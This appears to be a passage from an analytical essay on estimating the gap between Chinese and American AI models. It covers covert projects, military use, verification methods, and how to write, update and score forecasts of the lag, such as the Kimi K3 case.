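Large AI projects involve many people who could leak information about them. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, excluding the people who built and maintained the data centres. But a secret project could manage with a small, carefully vetted staff, and would need fewer people as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

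When researchers stop publishing, it can be a clue that they are working on something secret. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals no longer carried papers on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that the Allies were probably working on a bomb. A similar silence would reveal less about leading American AI labs, which already publish little, than about Chinese ones. If most of DeepSeek's 31 core authors stopped appearing on its papers within a few months and didn't appear at another company, an analyst would have good reason to ask where they had gone.

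Spies, intercepted messages and hacking matter most when the other side refuses to cooperate. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) quotes an assessment that intelligence services would probably detect any significant undeclared nuclear facility while another state was building it. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than through its own work. The nuclear record is encouraging, but it excludes any facilities that were never found. A nuclear programme also needs unusual materials and plants, while an AI project can use the same chips and buildings as an ordinary cloud company.

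None of this gives a probability that the CIA would find a secret Chinese lab. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check that nobody is doing forbidden research, including several for finding covert projects, but it ranks them by an informal judgement of costs and benefits.

Without public evidence, speculation about secret AI projects is hard to disprove. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Webster, a fellow at the Atlantic Council, suggests that a huge military complex near Beijing might hide an AI data centre. Webster acknowledges that there is no public evidence of large computing facilities there, but adds that China would try to conceal any. That is true, but it applies equally to every other building site in the country, so it is not evidence about this one. Cooling towers or a new high-voltage line would make the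 theory more credible.

### Military use

A country's armed forces may not use its best model, and may instead use a mediocre or foreign one. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from the People's Liberation Army's main research academy, had built a military chatbot called ChatBIT on an early version of Meta's Llama. The evidence was the researchers' own paper, which showed that they had tried the idea, but not that any unit had used the chatbot. China's lag behind the United States didn't affect the chatbot, since its underlying model was American.

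Most public evidence concerns organisations' military or government ties and their chip purchases. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge*, a report by the private intelligence company Strider, identifies 856 organisations involved in building China's AI data centres and finds documented ties to the PLA for 88 of them, about 10%. C4ADS found that most institutions buying restricted Nvidia chips in the procurement records it studied had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) describes a growing effort by the Chinese military to get American chips.

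A tie to the military is weak evidence of military use, because a university with defence contracts also teaches students and studies proteins. A purchase order shows that an institution wanted a chip and may have received it. A contract that named a model and the unit using it would be much stronger evidence, though it still wouldn't show whether the system worked. Anthropic wrote in an essay on AI leadership in 2028 that the Chinese Communist Party was already using AI to strengthen the army. The claim is plausible, but Anthropic is an interested party, and the claim is too general to show which models the army uses or what they do. Public sources can establish that the PLA wants AI and is buying it, but not, at present, how capable its best system is.

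### What outsiders could be allowed to see

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) sorts the methods by whose cooperation they need. A government can use satellites and spies without asking anyone. It needs the other country's consent to inspect a data centre, and chip manufacturers' help to have chips keep a record of their activity.

No international agreement provides for such inspections yet. Astral Codex Ten estimates that it would also take one or two years to develop devices that both countries would trust to monitor a data centre.

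Incident reporting is more developed, but it is mostly national. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries are a rare official source of information about unreleased systems. But the state can keep the reports confidential, so foreign governments may never see them. The law applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, about ten times the estimated training compute of DeepSeek V4.

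Shared testing has been tried at least once, in a pilot that Britain's AISI ran with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. The pilot used a chip feature called confidential computing. The lab supplies its encrypted model, the tester supplies its encrypted questions, and both can read the test program in advance. The chip then runs only that program and releases a short, signed result, which keeps the questions hidden from the lab and the weights hidden from the tester.

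This could solve much of the problem with closed models. A Chinese lab could let a foreign institute test an unreleased model without handing it over, and the institute could use its private benchmarks. But both would have to trust the chip, and Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and its competitor AMD's security technologies of this kind. A government that suspected the other side of knowing about an undisclosed vulnerability would have little reason to share its best test questions.

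## Combining the evidence into an estimate that can be checked

Outsiders will never see everything a foreign lab is doing, so a good estimate gives its own uncertainty and lets other people check it later. An analyst can produce one in six steps:

1. Write a question with a date and a measure.
2. Start from the range of past lags.
3. Adjust that range for current evidence.
4. Give probabilities instead of a single number.
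5. List what would change the estimate.
6. Score it once the answer is known.

Most published estimates of China's lag skip the first step and the last.

### Writing a question that has an answer

Mantic's *Will a Chinese-made AI beat o3's December score on Frontier Math*, a prediction-market question with a deadline at the end of 2025, shows how to do the first step well. It fixed the threshold at 25.2%, even if OpenAI's o3 later scored higher. It defined a Chinese-made model as one developed mainly by a Chinese organisation, and it included a rule for changes to the benchmark. Traders could read these rules before they bet, whether or not they agreed with them.

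The annual State of AI Report was less strict in grading its own prediction. In 2025 it predicted that a Chinese lab would overtake the American frontier "on a major leaderboard". Before the grading, its *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* said that winning "a narrow subtask" wouldn't count, and that the lead had to cover broad capability and survive routine updates. Kimi K3 then took first place in web development. The report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) graded the prediction a hit, though it acknowledged that K3 led on only one task, which made the prediction a miss by the earlier standard.

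The word "frontier" is similarly ambiguous. On January 11, 2024, the forecasting site Metaculus opened the question *Will there be a frontier Chinese AI model before 2027?*, and 37 forecasters put the chance at 81%. The site resolved it as yes five weeks later. But according to Epoch AI, no Chinese model passed GPT-4 until that May, so "frontier" must have meant something easier than matching the best American model.

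A forecast needs an exact deadline as well as a clear measure. Sentinel, a forecasting group, gave a 73% chance that a Chinese model would score at least 160 on the Epoch Capabilities Index "by March 2027". That could mean before March begins or before it ends. The difference may matter, because scaling01's trend line has Chinese models reaching 161 on March 7.

In April 2026 the same group had expected an open model with "Mythos-level capabilities" on December 15, 2026, with a 90% range from May 2026 to May 2028. A reader asked whether the forecasters had since become more pessimistic. They hadn't necessarily, because the April figure was an average date and the newer figure was the chance of success by a later date. The April forecast will be harder to score. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 on some hacking tests in October, but people could disagree about whether that makes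 it "Mythos-level".

### A forecast for the next Chinese flagship, as of June 2026

The forecast below is a reconstruction, and nobody seems to have published one like it before K3 came out. It uses only figures that were public by June 15, 2026, but anyone who chooses a range after seeing the result will be somewhat influenced by it.

The question is how far the next Chinese flagship will lag behind American models, measured as the time between American models reaching its level and its release. The next flagship is the first Chinese model after June 15 to raise the Chinese record on Epoch AI's index by at least one point, with a deadline of December 31. The lag is calculated from Epoch AI's own scores by interpolating between the American models that scored just above and just below the flagship.

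The starting point is Epoch AI's record since 2023, a lag of 4 to 14 months with an average of 7. Four pieces of evidence then shift it:

- CAISI had found DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind in April, and added that the American frontier "tends to lead" the Chinese one by roughly that much. This is a reason to stay at seven months or go higher.
- Epoch AI's average covers every day, while the lag on a release day is usually shorter.
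- On May 29 Epoch AI put the lag of open-weight models since January at four months, using a rule that favours the follower. This is another reason to go lower, but not all the way to four.
- The 14-month maximum dates from the long effort to match GPT-4, when several of today's leading Chinese labs were new or didn't exist. A repeat is possible but unlikely.

A reasonable forecast of the lag would then have been about six and a half months, with an 80% chance that it was between 4 and 10 months.

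| Lag at release | Probability |
|---|---|
| Under 4 months | 10% |
| 4 to 6 months | 30% |
| 6 to 8 months | 35% |
| 8 to 10 months | 15% |
| Over 10 months | 10% |

The percentages are judgements, and another analyst could defend somewhat different ones. It helps to record what would change them when making the estimate. A strong preview under a lab's own name would suggest a shorter lag. Tighter limits on rented chips, or better defences against distillation, would suggest a longer one. By November the limits had tightened and the defences had improved, which is roughly why Ahmed gave a lag of up to nine months. An analyst who had listed these possible changes in June would have known to lengthen the estimate.

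### What K3 did to the forecast

The preliminary figures put K3 between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind, and Epoch AI's own score later put it at 4.9 months. That is within the past range, near the low end. The reconstructed forecast gave that band a 30% probability, and its central estimate was about a month and a half too long.

The usual way to score a forecast is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, where an event that happens counts as 1 and one that doesn't counts as 0. The 81% on Metaculus, for a question that came out yes, therefore scores

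(1 − 0.81)² ≈ 0.036

Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The June forecast scores well on some parts and badly on others. It gave an 80% chance of a lag between 4 and 10 months, for a squared error of 0.04. It gave only a 40% chance of a lag under six months, for a squared error of 0.36, which is worse than the 0.25 for a coin flip. The squared errors for all five bands add up to 0.66, compared with 0.80 for a forecast that gave each band 20%. The June forecast was therefore somewhat better than ignorance, but one result can't show much more than that.

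Guesses are also better checked against the final measurement than a preliminary one. Within two days of K3's launch, scaling01 collected guesses of its score on Epoch AI's index. Scaling01's community expected 158–159, scaling01 would have guessed 156–157, and another commentator, Teortaxes, guessed 157–158. The preliminary calculation gave 155.5, below all three ranges. Epoch AI's later score was 157.3, inside Teortaxes' range and just above scaling01's.

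If K3's lag was within the normal range, the shock needs another explanation. Many people in Washington assumed a lead of 6 to 12 months, so a lag of five months seemed abnormal to them, though Epoch AI's record already included lags that short. Others overestimated K3. Fortune (2026) wrote that a Chinese developer had created "a Mythos-level model months ahead of schedule", but K3 scored nearly four points below scaling01's estimate for Mythos Preview, a gap equal to about three months of progress at the frontier. A lag of two months would have been surprising on this measure, but thezvi pointed out that K3's preliminary score was "exactly on the Chinese trend line".

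Within days of K3's release, Interconnects cut its estimate of the gap from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5. The eight Chinese record-setters from R1 to Qwen3.7-Max lagged by an average of 5.7 months at release, and adding K3 lowers that average to 5.6. These figures aren't quite comparable, because Interconnects was describing the gap at that moment, not an average. But someone tracking release-day lags would have had little reason to change their view of the next model.

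Still, eight releases are a very short record. If conditions never changed and releases differed only by chance, the ninth would have a two-in-nine chance, or 22%, of being either closer to the frontier or further behind it than all eight before it. An analyst should therefore leave at least a fifth of the probability outside the range seen so far. Conditions have changed several times since 2023, with reasoning models, new chip rules and the fight over distillation, so the true chance of a result outside that range is probably higher.

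### Updating on new signals

An analyst needs a way to revise the forecast when a new clue appears. The simplest method uses odds:

new odds = old odds × how many times likelier the clue is if the claim is true

The numbers in this example are illustrative. An analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a very strong Chinese model will appear by the end of the year. A newspaper then reports, citing an unnamed employee, that a lab's unreleased model has beaten all its targets. The analyst judges such a report five times as likely if a strong model is coming than if one isn't. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, and multiplying by five gives odds of 5 to 4, or a chance of about 56%.

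The next day a second newspaper runs the same story. If its evidence is as strong as the first newspaper's and independent of it, the odds rise to 25 to 4, or 86%. But if it spoke to the same employee, it would probably have run the story whether or not the employee was right. Its report might then be only 1.2 times as likely if a strong model is coming as if one isn't, which would raise the odds to 6 to 4, or 60%. In that case, an analyst who treated the two reports as independent would be far too confident.

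This happens with real evidence about Chinese AI. In spring 2026, Caixin Global (2026), China Daily and the State of AI Report's website all said that the performance gap had largely or effectively closed. All three were relaying Stanford's AI Index, so together they provided little more evidence than any one of them. The seven-month figure that witnesses and think tanks quote may likewise often come from Epoch AI. An analyst should find out where a source's number came from before counting that source as new evidence.

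The weak point of the method is the multiplier. To know that a clue is five times as likely to appear before a strong model as before a weak one or none, someone would have to count how often it has appeared in each case. Nobody seems to have done that for AI labs. Until someone does, it is safer to try a range of values. With a multiplier of 2, the same report raises the analyst's estimate from 20% to only 33%, and with a multiplier of 10 it raises it to 71%.

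### When sources disagree

When two sources disagree, they have often measured different things. In June 2026 Z.ai described GLM-5.2 as roughly between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which was then less than three weeks old. CAISI found the model about as capable as GPT-5.2, which was six months old. Both could have been right, because Z.ai was describing performance on "standard coding benchmarks" and CAISI was describing overall ability.

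The next step is to compare them on coding alone. On the public coding test SWE-Bench Verified, CAISI measured GLM-5.2 at 75% and Opus 4.8 at 87%. On CAISI's private coding test, GLM-5.2 scored well below even Opus 4.6. CAISI's tools and token limits may explain part of these gaps, but Z.ai's claim looks too generous even on coding.

If the sources still disagree after this, averaging them is usually a mistake. DeepSeek's benchmark scores implied that V4 was two months behind, and CAISI's implied eight. Neither set of tests supports the average of five months. An analyst should decide which tests are closer to the question, give those more weight, and widen the range in case that choice is wrong. For a question about office work in Chinese, DeepSeek's tests might deserve more weight than CAISI's.

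A source's self-interest is also a reason to widen the estimate's range. Only a record of past scores can show whether the source tends to overstate or understate progress.

### Reporting level, speed and potential

A single headline about Stanford's AI Index can obscure the differences between level, potential and speed. As Caixin Global summarised it, the best American and Chinese models were 2.7% apart. The same report counted 50 notable American models and 30 Chinese ones, put private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion, and credited China with 41% of the top papers. The first figure measures level, the others are closer to measuring potential, and none measures speed.

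An analyst can avoid the confusion by giving each a separate line, with its own measure. For the release of K3 it might look like this:

| | Measure | Estimate | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | Lag on Epoch AI's index | 4.9 months | Fairly high, within a month or two |
| Speed | Yearly rise in the best Chinese score | 12 to 16 points, against 14 for the American frontier | Low, since it depends on the starting date |
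| Potential | Ability to train a much larger successor | Depends on access to Nvidia's Blackwell chips | Very low |

Someone at Sentinel drew the same distinction when replying to the reader's question, saying that Chinese labs would reach Fable's level if the trend continued, but that a chip shortage could stop it. The statement "China is five months behind" on its own omits that possibility.

### Using reviewers

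People who read Chinese and people who have trained large models notice different mistakes, and few analysts can catch both kinds. The two groups should get different reviewing tasks.

The language reviewer should check quotations against the original, find out who first made a claim, and look for Chinese coverage that contradicts it. The engineer should ask whether the reported training was possible with the reported chips and time, and whether a new method is likely to work in a bigger model. For example, the most useful question about DeepSeek's V2 in May 2024 was whether its low-cost design would work in a bigger model, and reading Chinese wouldn't have helped answer it.

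Neither skill guarantees a good estimate of the lag, so it makes sense to ask every reviewer for a probability and compare their scores later. Reviewers should write down their numbers before they talk to each other, because otherwise they may all adopt the most senior person's guess, and five estimates would then provide no more information than one.

American intelligence agencies have trouble getting such reviewers. *Intelligence in an Age of Data-Driven Competition*, from SCSP, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded, reports that security rules keep out many qualified candidates because they have lived in China. Those are often the people who know its labs best. SCSP recommends mixing staff with and without security clearances. That seems sensible, since an uncleared reviewer can judge a public technical report as well as anyone. The agencies would still have to worry about foreign spies,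 but reviewers who don't see classified material would have few secrets to pass on.

### Proposed institutions

Several groups have proposed permanent bodies to do this work. By late 2026 parts of some of them existed.

The Cipher Brief's article on the DeepSeek surprise calls for regular net assessments, which compare the strengths of both sides. Under its proposal, the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for the US agencies, would prepare them with help from US and allied companies and brief Congress and the public once a year. No public assessment of this kind seems to have appeared. A yearly report would be too slow to keep up with new models, since nine Chinese models set clear new records in the 18 months from R1 to K3. It could be useful for assessing potential, which changes more slowly and which model tests can't measure.

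CAISI already provides much of what is needed to estimate the level of Chinese models. It has tested them repeatedly since September 2025, and in its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking it also noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were working at the country's frontier. But these evaluations measure how good a model is after its release and include no forecast of the next model that could later be scored.

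According to SCSP, people have called for a dedicated open-source intelligence body since the Cold War, and a presidential commission complained in 2005 that the agencies had no organisation to collect the mass of open information and make it available. SCSP wants the new body to have its own trained collectors, because foreign websites change addresses, remove documents and require local phone numbers. The CIA has an open-source centre, but the government doesn't seem to have created anything with the independence and resources SCSP had in mind.

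This proposal is probably the most useful for spotting the next DeepSeek early, because the evidence in 2024 was public. It would do less to improve estimates of the lag, which depend more on testing. SCSP also repeats an old estimate that over 80% of the information needed for intelligence and policy is available publicly or commercially, though it is unclear how anyone could measure this.

SCSP and The Cipher Brief both propose a Techno-Economic Intelligence Center. The Cipher Brief's proposal would build it from an office for economic security and emerging technology that the Director of National Intelligence had set up by early 2025. The matching name suggests that the two proposals have a common origin, so they shouldn't count as independent support for the idea.

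Agencies and labs already have some closer contact. American companies give CAISI special versions of their models, and Anthropic has told senators about distillation. The Cipher Brief recommends regular, mostly unclassified conversations, with fewer hurdles for intelligence analysts. Such conversations would have helped in January 2025 if company researchers really were less surprised than China specialists. The companies have their own interests, so agencies should ask them for dated forecasts, which a company can't quietly revise later.

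Allies have gone furthest with joint testing. UK AISI and CAISI tested K3 together within a week of its launch, though only for hacking. Two institutes can share the work and catch each other's technical errors. They would learn more if each also wrote its own conclusions first, because a joint result doesn't reveal how much two competent teams would differ. In the report that Huxiu published in Chinese translation, CNAS calls for allies to coordinate policy on Chinese models too, and for a centre where companies and governments share information about AI threats.

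The House Homeland Security Committee's report of November 2026 suggests that Congress has priorities other than predicting what Chinese labs will do next. Its recommendations come under five headings, which cover building an American alternative, finding out where Chinese models are running, sharing threat information, punishing illicit distillation, and setting rules with allies. A classified annex may contain predictions, but outsiders couldn't score them.

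### Who keeps score

None of these government bodies seems to have published a record of how accurate its forecasts have been. State of AI Report has published one for its own predictions. Of the 69 it has graded since 2018, it counts 33 as hits (48%), 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses. A 48% hit rate would be excellent for long shots but poor for predictions considered nearly certain, and the report gives no probabilities to show how likely it considered each prediction.

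One of those predictions is a rare example of foresight about what DeepSeek would do, though it didn't name DeepSeek or China. The 2024 State of AI Report forecast that an open-source rival to OpenAI's o1 would beat it on a range of reasoning benchmarks, and DeepSeek soon released R1. R1 beat o1 only narrowly, by 79.8% to 79.2% on one mathematics test and 49.2% to 48.9% on software repair.

Metaculus publishes scores, but it has few questions about Chinese labs, and those are a poor match for the question of how advanced the labs are. In Metaculus' *If at least one frontier AI model has been trained* (2024), 26 forecasters gave a 15% chance that a Chinese frontier model would have been trained on American cloud computers by the end of 2024. The question resolved as no, which gives the forecast a Brier score of about 0.02. That score looks excellent, but a secret rental might never have been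 discovered.

The closest thing to a forecast of the lag is Metaculus' *How many months after a Western actor trains a 1e26 FLOP model* (2023), though it concerns training compute, not capability. Only 14 people took part. Their median was 11.6 months, with half of their combined probability between 6.6 and 16.1 months. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3 had passed the 1e26 FLOP threshold by February 2025, and that Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released that September, used about a seventh of the threshold. The question has not been officially resolved and is scheduled to be in 2030.

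Larger projects have concentrated on AI in general. Open Philanthropy (2023) reviewed 111 Metaculus questions about AI progress that it had commissioned in 2019, 69 of which had clear answers by June 2023. The review broke down accuracy by subject, crowd size and how far ahead people were forecasting. Forecasts of the Chinese lag need the same kind of analysis. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel brings together AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* lists questions from the panel's eighth round about AGI, AI's effect on society and the length of tasks AI can complete, but none about the gap between countries.

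No panel appears to have published scored forecasts of how many months one country's models trail another's. Sentinel's 73% forecast will be among the first that anyone can check against Epoch AI's index. Its Brier score will be 0.07 if a Chinese model reaches 160 on the index in time, and 0.53 if none does.

CAISI or Epoch AI could start a proper record with little extra work by attaching a forecast for the next Chinese flagship to each evaluation of the current one. At the pace of flagship releases since R1, collecting ten forecasts would take nearly two years. Even then, a forecaster whose "80%" ranges were right only 60% of the time would have a 17% chance of getting eight or more of the ten right.
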